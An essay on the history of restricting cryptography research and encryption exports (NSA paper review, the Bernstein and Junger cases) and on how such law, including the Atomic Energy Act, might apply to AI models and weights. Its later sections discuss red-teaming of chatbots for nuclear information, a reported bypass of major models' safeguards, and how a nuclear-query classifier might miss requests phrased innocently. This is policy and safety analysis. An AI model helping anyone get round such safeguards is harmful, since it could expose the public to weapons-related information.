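The study group first considered requiring researchers to submit every cryptography paper to the NSA. The members rejected this, partly because they felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed, and partly because they expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system. A draft from September 1980 was "largely, but not completely, voluntary". If an author and the NSA disagreed, an advisory committee would recommend whether the government should try to restrain publication. The final proposal, in 1981, instead called for a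 trial in which nobody had to submit a paper or follow the NSA's advice.

Every member except Davida accepted it. In a minority report, he argued against any restraints. He did not think anyone could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He had told Congress that a programmer with a microprocessor could turn an abstract procedure into an encryption machine almost overnight. He also feared that a voluntary system would be a first step toward a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

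Davida was right that drawing a line is difficult. The Diffie–Hellman method is a piece of number theory and also, with little extra work, a usable product. His prediction about compulsion was too pessimistic, since the review stayed voluntary. The committee shared his fear at the time, warning that cryptography might acquire the "born classified" status of nuclear information "by regulation or by agreement" if Congress did nothing, though it found no evidence that private ideas in the field already had that status.

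### How the review worked

The procedure was simple:

1. The NSA consulted the technical societies, decided which research areas it wanted to see and invited authors to send in their manuscripts.
2. An author who chose to take part sent the paper to the NSA at the same time as to a journal.
3. The NSA returned it "promptly". It could propose changes, deletions or a delay, and was to explain its reasons "to the extent feasible".
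4. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by a committee of five. The director of the NSA appointed two of them and the president's science adviser appointed three.
5. The author and the journal then decided for themselves what to publish.

The proposal set no fixed number of days, at least in Wallerstein's account, although the 1980 draft had called for strict time limits. Authors wanted prompt answers. Before the review existed, Deavours had sent the NSA his 100-page paper on how Polish mathematicians attacked the German Enigma machine before the Second World War, and had asked for an answer in about two weeks. About three months later, an official telephoned and asked him not to publish, because "it would hurt us".

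Deavours was willing to hold the paper back but wanted "a decent reason". The NSA had trouble giving reasons for anything. Boak explained the problem using the Data Encryption Standard, the government's approved code for unclassified data. If the agency said whether it could break the code, it would reveal how far its skill extended. Asking for a particular theorem to be cut could reveal something similar. The committee of five was meant to help, since an author who could not see the evidence might still trust people the NSA had not chosen.

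### The results

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the new procedure. It thought two had implications for national security, and Wallerstein reports that both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. He does not say whether the authors changed, delayed or withdrew those papers. The National Research Council wrote in 1996 that the NSA had requested only a few changes and that there seemed to be no lasting chilling effect on academic research.

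The 46 papers were a substantial share of a small field's output. Wallerstein estimated that a few dozen researchers were producing fewer than 100 papers a year, so if the 46 arrived over a year or so, the NSA was seeing roughly half of them.

The agency had been more successful at keeping papers out of print before the review began. Deavours told Congress that it had caused *Cryptologia* to lose three articles in three years, including his own paper on Enigma. Robert Morris of Bell Labs withdrew an article on breaking an obsolete American cipher machine, apparently after a visit from NSA staff. Scientists at Sandia Labs, a government weapons laboratory, withdrew their offer to submit an article they had prepared on prime numbers relevant to RSA after someone put pressure on their superiors.

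This account comes from one editor, who knew of two of the cases only second-hand, but it suggests that the formal procedure was better for authors than what came before it. Under it, authors knew what the NSA could ask for and had someone to appeal to. They also knew they could refuse, which may not have been obvious to a scientist whose boss had just received a call from an intelligence agency.

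In 1980 the House committee had urged the NSA to drop its attitude of "The less published in public cryptography, the better". The agency was asking private citizens and government employees to hold back papers without telling them why, and the committee warned that the agency could exhaust their goodwill. Objecting to two of 46 papers looks like an improvement, though the NSA may never have received the papers that worried it most.

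### What the NSA could see

The review gave the NSA a steady supply of manuscripts, with their authors' names, months before they appeared in journals. It cost very little and required no court, law or secrecy order. It also gave the agency a reason to talk to academics, whose help it was beginning to want. Boak acknowledged in 1981 that the NSA had "no monopoly on brains", and thought academics and companies might help the government enough to offset the loss of secrecy.

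The NSA already knew about a good deal of academic cryptography research. It saw NSF grant proposals, MIT sent it papers, and Inman told Congress that he was aware of "an awful lot" of academic work through cooperation. Some of the 46 papers must have described research that the NSA had known about since the grant proposal.

The review missed anyone who did not intend to publish. Boak observed that companies usually had no interest in publishing detailed research on breaking codes, so an industrial laboratory could find a serious weakness and have no paper to submit. The NSA could not count on foreign researchers to submit their papers either, and anyone who agreed with Davida could ignore the invitation.

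Wallerstein reports that the NSA was not entirely satisfied. It worried that the arrangement would set a precedent, and it disliked reviewing papers at the same time as the journals, because referees might already be reading a dangerous result while officials were deciding what to do about it. The NSA did not get a first look at the papers, which is what it proposed for AI companies' findings in 2026.

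The NSA most feared that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, would slip through the system. This is a fair criticism of voluntary review. Most papers are harmless, and their authors lose nothing by submitting them. A researcher with a sensational result has more reason not to, because officials might ask for a delay and somebody else could publish first. Aftergood, the secrecy expert at FAS, told Corrigan-Gibbs that a researcher with a breakthrough is "an interested party". Hellman, too, later felt that he had followed his ego in the 1970s instead of working out what was right, although he would still have done most of what he did.

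### Merkle's paper and the decline of the review

In 1989 Merkle was working for Xerox and had written a paper on encryption designed to run quickly in software. The NSA objected to its publication, and Xerox complied. But copies were already circulating, and one reached John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy activist. That July he posted the paper to an internet discussion group, where anyone could copy it. Merkle published a version of the work at a cryptography conference the next year.

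The NSA had persuaded Xerox, just as someone had earlier persuaded the managers at Sandia. An employer can be easier to influence than a tenured professor. Technology companies also had a reason to stay on good terms with the NSA, because it advised the State Department on export licenses for encryption products. But the NSA's understanding was only with Xerox, and Gilmore did not work there, so it could not stop him from sharing his copy of the paper.

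Inman remembered the review lasting about a decade before it "fell apart". The National Research Council, by contrast, described the procedure as still in effect in 1996. Both may be right, because a voluntary program can stay on the books long after people have stopped paying attention to it. (The Council also dates its start to 1980, but the study group was still revising its proposal that October.)

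Inman blamed the decline on the "explosion" of uses for cryptography. The review had suited a field of a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, but the field outgrew that size as more companies and universities took up cryptography. The NSA had also been able to read all the papers and was competent to judge them. Wallerstein thought these conditions were unusual enough that other sciences could not easily copy the system.

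The NSA had ways to influence cryptography besides reviewing papers. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that Inman got the Office of Naval Research to commit to coordinating its grants with the agency. The NSA also influenced the design of the Data Encryption Standard. It wanted IBM, which designed the cipher, to shorten its keys from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker must try, so the compromise made an exhaustive search 256 times easier. The NSA could shorten the keys without asking anyone to withhold a paper, and most users had no practical alternative to the standard.

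The damage Inman had feared was slow to arrive. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that strong encryption became available but few people outside governments wanted it, so the NSA lost less foreign intelligence than it had expected. By 2014 he was as worried about poorly protected American companies as Hellman had been in the 1970s. If he faced the same decision again, he said, he would want to know how quickly the researchers could get their systems into use. Inman had argued harder for limits than any other official, but he came to think he had underrated the benefits of publication. He was judging with hindsight, so his change of mind does not prove that restraint was pointless.

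### The Corson panel and the 1985 directive

The cryptography dispute was part of a larger argument over whether open American science was helping the Soviet Union. The National Academy of Sciences set up a panel on the question under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. Wallerstein wrote his history of the cryptography dispute for the panel. The panel rejected "security through secrecy" in its 1982 report and concluded that broad controls would discourage research and eventually weaken the technology on which American security depended. It also recommended limiting the use of contract clauses to control scientific information.

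The panel would have allowed restrictions on university research only in a technology that met four conditions. The technology had to be developing quickly, with little time between basic science and application. It had to have direct military uses, or involve production techniques with both civilian and military uses. Its transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term. And the United States had to be the only source of the information, apart from friendly countries with equally secure controls.

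Cryptography arguably met the first two conditions, since a theorem could become a working machine within days and armies depended on codes. The last condition was much harder to meet, because by 1982 mathematicians around the world had read about public-key cryptography, and an American who withheld a paper could not stop a colleague abroad from publishing the same result.

The Reagan administration settled the matter for federally funded research in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which also defined fundamental research. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control of the results, the funding agency must control them by classifying them, and it should decide before awarding the grant whether this is likely to be necessary. Agencies may not restrict how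 researchers carry out or report unclassified work unless a statute allows it.

This rule was clearer than the one Adleman had faced in 1980, when he had to hold back unclassified results for up to 60 days while officials decided what to do. The NSA could still ask for papers, since a request is not a restriction. The rule did not cover research that companies funded themselves. Because it made an exception for statutes, the government could also still use the Arms Export Control Act, which Meyer had cited in 1977.

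## Export controls on encryption software and the Bernstein case

The Arms Export Control Act, which Meyer had cited in 1977, lets the president require a license to export weapons. For years the government counted encryption software as a weapon. A company that wanted to sell strong encryption abroad had to show it to officials first, and so did Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish his code. Bernstein sued, and judges had to decide whether a computer program is speech.

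### Code as a munition

The State Department required an export license for items on its Munitions List. The list included software that could keep information secret, except for some uses, such as cash machines, and certain mass-market products. According to the National Research Council, most products with keys longer than 40 bits were still on the list in 1996. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a computer that tries a million a second can test them all in under two weeks. The same computer would need more than 2,000 years to test every value of a 56-bit key, the length used in the government's own Data Encryption Standard.

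The rules also covered "technical data", meaning information needed to design, make or operate an item on the list. Patel (1996), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, explains that disclosing technical data to a foreigner counted as an export even inside the United States. A professor could therefore export technical data by teaching a class that included a foreign student. The exemptions for published information and for principles commonly taught in universities applied only to technical data, so a program on the Munitions List stayed on it even if anyone could read the program in a library.

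An appeals court had upheld this system's controls on technical data in 1978, in a case about a tape-wrapping technique useful for missile parts. It did so only after interpreting them to cover only information "significantly and directly related" to specific items on the list.

### The Snuffle program

Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote Snuffle, an encryption program. The appeals judge Betty Fletcher wrote in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) that he meant it partly as a political argument. The export rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output from which nobody can practically recover the input. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd because anyone could build a cipher around a hash function, and Snuffle showed how. The code took up fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not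 encrypt anything until someone added one.

On June 30, 1992, Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a license for his paper on Snuffle and for two programs, one to encrypt and one to decrypt. Seven weeks later the department told him that Snuffle was a munition. He couldn't tell whether that included the paper, so in July 1993 he asked about five items separately. In October the department answered that all five were munitions, including the paper and two sets of instructions in English.

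In June 1995, after Bernstein had sued, the department said it had meant only the programs. It later explained that he could publish or teach the instructions, but would need a license if he intended to help a foreigner operate encryption software. Officials had apparently treated a mathematics paper as a munition for nearly two years. Bernstein's September 1993 appeal was still unanswered in April 1996.

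### What officials learned and what it cost

Licensing gave the government a better view of commercial encryption than patents or voluntary review did. Companies wanted foreign customers and had to submit their products for review to get them. The NSA advised on the licensing decisions. According to FindLaw's *Piecing Together the Encryption Puzzle*, it tended to be the most active of the reviewing agencies, and its experts typically understood the products without much explanation. The agency presumably also learned from the applications who abroad wanted strong encryption.

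But companies needed no license to sell at home, and the government did not learn about foreign products through licensing. Like patents and voluntary review, licensing also did not reveal weaknesses that people found in ciphers and kept to themselves.

This arrangement caused delay and uncertainty for developers. Companies told the National Research Council that they were "effectively at the mercy" of the regulators and so had a reason not to criticize the process in public. Bernstein gave the court statements from other people affected by the rules. One had broken them by posting an encryption program on the internet, and another had faced a criminal investigation for publishing one. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, said he had censored his own work for fear of breaking the rules.

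### The district court rulings

Programmers usually write *source code*, which is text in a language such as C that other programmers can read. A program called a compiler translates it into *object code*, a string of 0s and 1s that a computer can execute. The government argued that Bernstein's source code was conduct, because its purpose was to make a computer do something.

In April 1996, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, Judge Marilyn Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the argument that source code is functional and therefore not speech. She found no meaningful difference between a programming language and German or French. Recipes and do-it-yourself manuals are also functional, she wrote, but they are still speech. She compared code to a player piano roll, which the First Amendment protects as music even though it directs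 an instrument rather than a musician.

Patel ruled only on source code. In an endnote, she put off deciding whether low-level languages, which are closer to what the machine executes, are speech. She did write that "even object code" operates as a language, and people who cite her for the view that all software is speech can point to that sentence. But her ruling only allowed Bernstein's lawsuit to go ahead.

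That December she ruled that licensing encryption software under the arms rules was an unlawful prior restraint. On November 15 President Clinton had already ordered control of nonmilitary encryption exports moved from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which issued its own regulations on December 30.

The new rules were in some ways stricter about publishing. Posting encryption code on the internet counted as an export unless the author took precautions to prevent access from abroad. The exemptions for published material, teaching and fundamental research covered other software but not encryption software. An author could export a printed book containing source code without a license, but needed one to export the same code on a disk. The department reserved the right, however, to control printed code that a scanner could read.

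Patel struck down these rules too in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997), decided in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She applied a test that the Supreme Court had developed for film censorship. Under this test, a censor must decide within a short, fixed time, the applicant must be able to get a prompt ruling from a judge, and the censor must go to court to justify the ban.

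The Commerce Department's system failed on every point. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. Courts could not review a refusal. Officials could refuse any export they thought inconsistent with "national security and foreign policy interests", so applicants had almost no way to know what they would allow.

The exception for print also weakened the government's case. Its lawyers conceded that people could turn printed code into working software, though this took some skill. Patel replied that the most dangerous adversaries were the ones most likely to make the effort.

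She did not hold that encryption was beyond regulation, and she criticized both sides for exaggerating. She thought Bernstein wrote as if the consequences of speech were irrelevant, while the government wrote as if what code expresses could be separated from what it does. Her injunction protected only Bernstein and people who used, discussed or published his program. Three days later she suspended the injunction, according to the Department of Justice's *Judge Stays Order in Encryption Case* (1997), and it stayed suspended during the appeal.

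### The appeals court opinion and its withdrawal

On May 6, 1999, a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for Bernstein. Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs, and the government had offered no evidence to the contrary. The government argued that code loses its constitutional protection because it can control a computer. Fletcher answered that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" could not remove that protection. She added that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this would not entitle the government to license speech.

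Accounts of the opinion differ on whether it protected object code. In a footnote, Fletcher expressly gave no opinion on that question, because Snuffle did not involve object code and neither side had submitted evidence that cryptographers use it to express anything. She also wrote that much software is surely not expressive. But the court's order covered object code and even encryption hardware, because the regulations defined them together with source code and she would not rewrite the regulations line by line to save the acceptable parts. Accounts probably differ because some treat the scope of the order as a ruling on what counts as speech.

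Her reasoning may even count against protecting object code. She stressed that people write source code for other people to read and that a computer cannot run it directly, and neither point applies to object code, which is a string of 0s and 1s that a computer can run.

Judge Thomas Nelson, who dissented, thought that exporting source code was more like conduct than speech. He argued that most people who want encryption software never read the code and only want to keep their messages secret. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules violated his own rights as an academic, but not that they were invalid for everyone. Nelson was probably right about most users. Fletcher answered that the rules also regularly subjected scientists to censorship review, and that the evidence did not show that expressive uses were rare.

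The government had not claimed that publishing Snuffle would cause the direct and immediate harm that Justice Stewart required in 1971 to block publication. Fletcher therefore did not have to weigh a serious danger against the right to publish, which Warren had tried to do in the *Progressive* case.

On September 30, less than five months after the opinion was issued, Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, withdrew it and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel. A withdrawn opinion is not binding, though lawyers can still use its arguments. The government changed the regulations in January 2000, before the larger panel had ruled.

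### Junger v. Daley

Junger wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. He also worried that the rules might stop him from accepting foreign students, according to ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a license. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook, but not an electronic copy if it contained the controlled code.

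A district judge ruled against Junger in 1998, reasoning that people overwhelmingly export encryption code for what it does. The appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which includes Ohio, reversed that decision on April 4, 2000. *Junger v. Daley* (Martin, 2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can.

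Martin gave the government more room than Fletcher had. He thought judges should consider what code does when they decide how far the government may regulate it, and that national security can outweigh the right to publish. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rules would reduce it. Martin did not decide whether the encryption rules met this standard, and sent the case back to the district court to consider the new regulations.

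*Junger* is the stronger precedent because the court never withdrew it, but it establishes less. In a third case, in 1996, a Washington court upheld the arms export rules against a man who wanted to export encryption programs on a diskette, but did not decide whether source code was speech.

### Why the controls gave way

Like Inman, the officials who defended the controls wanted to keep reading foreign messages. William Lowell, the State Department official in charge of arms export licensing, told the court that the spread of encryption would help foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers conceal their communications. Clinton's 1996 order added that exports could do harm even where people could get comparable products from other countries.

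This last claim has some merit because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. Keeping strong encryption out of popular American products could leave a lot of foreign traffic readable, even if a determined buyer could find something better elsewhere.

But the argument weakened as foreign companies entered the market. Their products reached customers without any American review, so a rule that drove buyers to them reduced both the government's visibility into the market and American companies' sales. Patel noted that billions of dollars could be at stake.

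*Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of the National Research Council's report on cryptography policy, described a conflict between intelligence gathering and the security needs of legitimate businesses. The report concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. It recommended progressively relaxing export controls without abolishing them, and making products with 56-bit keys easy to export.

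The Clinton administration first tried a compromise that let companies sell stronger encryption if the authorities could still get the keys. In 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but left a copy of the key for law enforcement. Almost all the written comments on the plan opposed it. Under the 1996 rules, companies could export 56-bit products after a one-time review if they promised to develop versions with recoverable keys.

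According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the administration retreated from that condition in 1998. In September 1999 it announced that, after a technical review, companies could export encryption of any strength to most customers, except in countries it linked to terrorism. Rules issued in January 2000 put this into effect, and rules issued that October further eased exports to 23 countries.

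It is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed. The announcement came four months after Fletcher's opinion, which suggests the lawsuits mattered. But the administration had begun relaxing the rules before she wrote it, and Patel's injunction had never taken effect. Business pressure and foreign competition would probably have forced some change anyway.

The 2000 rules kept the technical review, so officials could still examine many products they no longer intended to stop. For source code that anyone could download freely, an author only had to send the government a copy or the internet address by the time of posting, whereas Bernstein had spent years trying to find out what he was allowed to publish.

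### Source code and model weights

An AI researcher who publishes source code is in much the same position as Bernstein, because people write the code that trains or runs a model and others read it to learn how the method works. The case for protecting a paper on a new attack on a cipher as speech is even stronger, since Patel called Bernstein's paper "speech of the most protected kind" and the government did not disagree.

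Model weights are much harder to classify because nobody can read most of the numbers as a statement of anything. This is a serious problem under Fletcher's reasoning, since she protected source code as text that people write for human understanding. Patel's piano roll comparison is more helpful to someone who wants to publish weights, but she was not ruling on anything like them. None of these cases settled how to classify weights, a question that gained practical importance with the government's 2026 export directive on AI models.

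A court would probably want evidence about how researchers use weights. Scientists share them so that others can test a model, study its internal workings or build on it, and a publisher could argue that this is scientific communication. The government could reply that most people download weights to run the model, as Nelson said of encryption code. Even if a court accepted that weights are speech, Martin's approach would let it consider what the model can do. A model that can break into computer networks would give the government a stronger case than Snuffle did.

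A company that sends its weights privately to a foreign partner, instead of publishing them, looks more like the missile contractor of 1978 than like Bernstein. In the contractor's case, the court upheld the controls.

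## Applying the Atomic Energy Act to AI models

Export controls apply when someone sends model weights to a foreigner, but the Atomic Energy Act can apply even when one American tells another something. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson of Princeton argue that the Act may already cover AI. They write that if a chatbot assembles public facts into a nuclear weapon design, its answer could be Restricted Data, and so could published weights if people can retrieve such an answer from them. They have no court decision about AI to cite and rely mainly on the *Progressive* injunction.

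### Answers that combine public facts

The Atomic Energy Act's "all data" wording supports the case for applying it to AI models, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also interprets it as covering data that neither belongs to the government nor comes from government research. In 1979 the government said the danger of Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Morland took about a year to find and combine them, while a model trained on the same encyclopedias he used could attempt this in minutes.

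But the Justice Department long doubted that the definition of Restricted Data covered private work at all, and no appeals court has settled the question. The 1979 argument also depended on the combination of information being new. A chatbot that repeats one published article doesn't combine anything, but officials might still object because Restricted Data stays classified after a leak.

Models also produce false answers. Someone who asks for a weapon design may get one that is stated confidently but would never work, and the Act's phrase "all data" has no exception for errors. Morland's article also contained mistakes, and the government still won an order blocking its publication. An AI company might not employ anyone who can tell whether an answer is dangerous or useless.

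Zhang and Henderson suggest that models become more likely to fall under the Act as they approach the ability of an undergraduate physicist, citing John Aristotle Phillips, who designed a bomb as an undergraduate. Models have since gone well past undergraduate physics, but that doesn't settle much about whether they fall under the Act, because a plausible sketch is far from a working weapon.

Procedure is another obstacle, because the energy secretary or deputy secretary must sign each decision to classify private information. That is manageable for one magazine article but unworkable for a chatbot that answers millions of questions. Officials could instead try to classify a whole subject, as they did with certain private information about the SILEX enrichment method.

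### Who communicates

Zhang and Henderson think a model that gives instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data. But a model is not a person under the Act, so prosecutors would have to charge the company or the user.

The company built and runs the service to answer questions, so it somewhat resembles a publisher. But *The Progressive*'s editors had read Morland's article and chosen to print it, whereas a company usually hasn't seen a chatbot's answer before the user does. The user may not have committed a crime either. The Act punishes *acquiring* Restricted Data only if the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, so a student who asks out of curiosity is probably safe until they pass the answer on.

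Zhang and Henderson also worry that AI systems doing research on their own might reconstruct nuclear secrets. If such a system stores a result that nobody reads, it is hard to say that anyone has communicated it. The Act's separate duty to report useful nuclear discoveries might still apply, for example if the system found a better way to enrich uranium. That duty falls on the person who makes the discovery, and it is unclear whether this would be the company, the user or nobody.

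Zhang and Henderson see a "high chance" of liability even when a model draws only on public sources. That estimate seems too high, since Warren held nobody liable and officials in 1980 had little hope of convicting private citizens. An injunction against an AI company seems more likely than a conviction.

### Published weights and private weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if training encodes nuclear information in such a model, the whole model might be secret from that moment, or perhaps only the weights that encode it. If a company keeps its weights private and can block dangerous answers, they think the law might cover only the answers.

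The statute gives some support to the claim about open weights, because its ban extends to information "involving or incorporating Restricted Data", which could describe a file of numbers that nobody can read as text. However, a model's knowledge is usually spread across many weights that also serve other purposes. In 1979 the Energy Department could offer to rewrite the secret portions of Morland's article, but nobody can reliably do the same to a model. Officials might therefore have to treat the whole model as secret, including its knowledge of unrelated subjects.

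The Act offers less support for an exception for closed models. A weapon drawing is Restricted Data even in a locked safe, and the definition does not exempt information behind a filter. If weights are Restricted Data because of what people can extract from them, that remains true on the company's own servers. An employee who copied them to an outside data center might then be communicating Restricted Data, which would make it very difficult to run an AI company.

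The distinction works better as a rule about communication. Under that rule, a company has not disclosed an answer if it blocks the model from giving it, but posting the model's weights discloses everything people can extract from them.

This still assumes that the filter works, but Zhang and Henderson concede that safeguards added after training are "fairly porous". *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, got past the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. This weakens the case for treating closed models as safely contained, though it doesn't show that any of them would reveal a nuclear secret.

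The company running a closed model can fix a filter or shut down the service after a mistake, but nobody can recall open weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Warren's argument about irreversible harm is therefore strongest for open weights, but only before release. After release, an injunction against the developer would do little to contain the information, just as the injunction against *The Progressive* did little once Hansen's letter had appeared in print.

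### Company warnings as "reason to believe"

Proving "reason to believe", as the Act's lesser offense requires, is hard for prosecutors if the company never saw the data.

Zhang and Henderson think a company's own warnings could help fill the gap. They quote an October 2024 statement in which Anthropic recalled warning that frontier models "might pose real risks in the cyber and CBRN domains" within two to three years. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Anthropic added that it now believed those risks were substantially closer. Zhang and Henderson also point out that Warren seemed to assume the publishers' reason to believe once he had found the information potentially harmful.

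The wording of the offense works against prosecutors because it requires reason to believe that "such data will be utilized" to do harm. That refers to particular information and to what will happen with it. A warning that future models might be dangerous in several fields doesn't identify any data, and it describes only a possibility of harm. Prosecutors would have much better evidence if officials had warned the company about a specific kind of answer, as they warned *The Progressive* about a specific manuscript.

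Treating general warnings as guilty knowledge would also discourage companies from looking for dangers and publishing what they find. Those that did would be the easiest to prosecute, while a company that never looked could plead ignorance. Still, a company that has issued such a warning can't credibly say the possibility never occurred to it. Its position is worse if its monitoring system flags a conversation and the company lets it continue, because it then knows something about that specific conversation.

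### State AI laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models liable for certain catastrophes, including mass casualties from nuclear weapons. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson argue that even if the bill had become law, the Atomic Energy Act might have overridden the nuclear part. Under the doctrine of field preemption, states cannot regulate a subject that Congress has reserved entirely for the federal government. They say the Act has no savings clause, a provision that would preserve state law.

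Their argument is convincing for secrecy. A state could hardly decide which weapon designs are secret, or make a company publish test results that the Energy Department had classified. The argument is less convincing for liability after an attack. The Act's section on cooperation with states does not limit their authority to regulate for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards, though other parts of the Act might. And in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), a case about plutonium contamination, the Supreme Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not bar punitive damages under Oklahoma law. A court might similarly let California make an AI company pay victims without letting the state regulate nuclear secrets. The Act would not affect state rules on biological weapons or hacking, since it does not cover those subjects.

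Congress considered a much broader ban in 2025, when a budget bill initially barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Hung (2026) notes that the provision never became law but sees lasting pressure to centralize authority over AI. De La Bruyère (2025) finds a model in the 1954 Act, which opened nuclear technology to private companies under centralized federal oversight. That may be a good reason for Congress to write federal AI rules, but it does not mean the 1954 Act already contains them. In July 2026, the law firm Paul, Weiss described federal AI policy as a collection of orders and directives with no overarching regulations.

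States have meanwhile passed their own AI laws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act among the laws that the company's compliance framework covers.

### Testing for secrets a company cannot hold

A company that wants to keep its chatbot from revealing nuclear secrets needs to know what those secrets are, but it generally cannot lawfully find out. Officials could not simply grade the chatbot's answers and share the grades with employees who lack clearances, because marking an answer correct might reveal a secret.

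Companies can do some testing without classified information. OpenAI recruited nine radiological and nuclear specialists to test a version of its o1 model that it had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. The tests used unclassified but potentially sensitive information. Such tests can show whether a model handles difficult nuclear questions, but not how close its answers come to information that is still classified.

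The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear warheads and for preventing proliferation, could go further. In April 2024 its experts began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, or trying to make it misbehave. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, they worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used in one before. There, people who knew the answers could judge the model's output without Anthropic needing a copy of the secrets.

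The pilot program ran until February 2025 and included the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether either model revealed anything important. In October 2024, President Biden had given the Energy Department 120 days to try to build a system for testing AI models quickly, including with Restricted Data.

### The classifier

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing nuclear weapons rather than about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the agency prepared the list at a classification level that allowed the company to use it. The company then built a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

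Anthropic and the NNSA tested the classifier on invented prompts because the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. The NNSA supplied examples, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some harmful and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the process.

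In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries and flagged none of the benign ones. It labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly.

These figures imply that about 73 percent of the test prompts were weapons queries. Every mistake was a missed weapons query, so 5.2 percent of the weapons queries must equal 3.8 percent of all the prompts. A set of 300 would have had roughly 219 weapons queries, of which the classifier missed 11, and only 81 benign prompts.

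Real conversations are very different from the test, since almost nobody in them is trying to build a bomb. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It would raise about 100 false alarms for every dangerous conversation it caught. The test can't rule out a 1 percent error rate, because a classifier with that rate would get through 81 benign prompts without a mistake nearly half the time. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) also reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If it used the same prompts for both, the score would overstate the classifier's accuracy.

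By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier experimentally on some of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless.

The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but Anthropic gave no numbers, and the testers' prompts were deliberately alarming, whereas someone who knew about the classifier would presumably try to sound innocent.

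Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, called the project "security theater". Khlaaf argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is unnecessary if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Morland's experience partly answers this objection, because he worked out a good deal without ever seeing a classified document, and a model might do the same. But Khlaaf is right to ask for evidence that there is something to protect, and the best evidence is in test results that neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has published.

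### Access that depends on agreement

The arrangement lets the government's own experts examine a private product for nuclear secrets without waiting for someone to send them a manuscript, which they could not do in 1979. Its scope is narrow, however. The NNSA did not use real users' conversations to check the classifier, and a search for nuclear secrets provides little evidence of whether a model can break codes. Anthropic had also already released Claude 3 Sonnet when the testing began, and the agreement does not appear to give the NNSA any power to block a model.

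Under the Atomic Energy Act, the government can threaten a developer with an injunction. Zhang and Henderson also point to the power of the energy secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, to subpoena testimony and documents. It is less clear whether officials could also make a company run tests for them. They would also need some reason to suspect the model. Voluntary testing could supply that reason, which might make a cautious company reluctant to volunteer.

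Anthropic offered its approach to other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The known arrangements between other AI companies and the nuclear laboratories are mostly about using models, not testing them for misuse. The NNSA (2025) announced in August that OpenAI's models were running on a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos. OpenAI researchers with security clearances would also review the laboratories' uses of its models and advise on safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. Having cleared employees could make classified testing easier to arrange, but helping weapons scientists use a model is different from testing what information it gives the public.

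Smaller developers may have no such contacts. Zhang and Henderson think that private conversations with officials might work for a few large companies, but that others need clear thresholds and an established process. A classifier also does little for a company that publishes its weights, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the classifier. The NNSA's method therefore helps least with open models, where Zhang and Henderson's legal argument is strongest.

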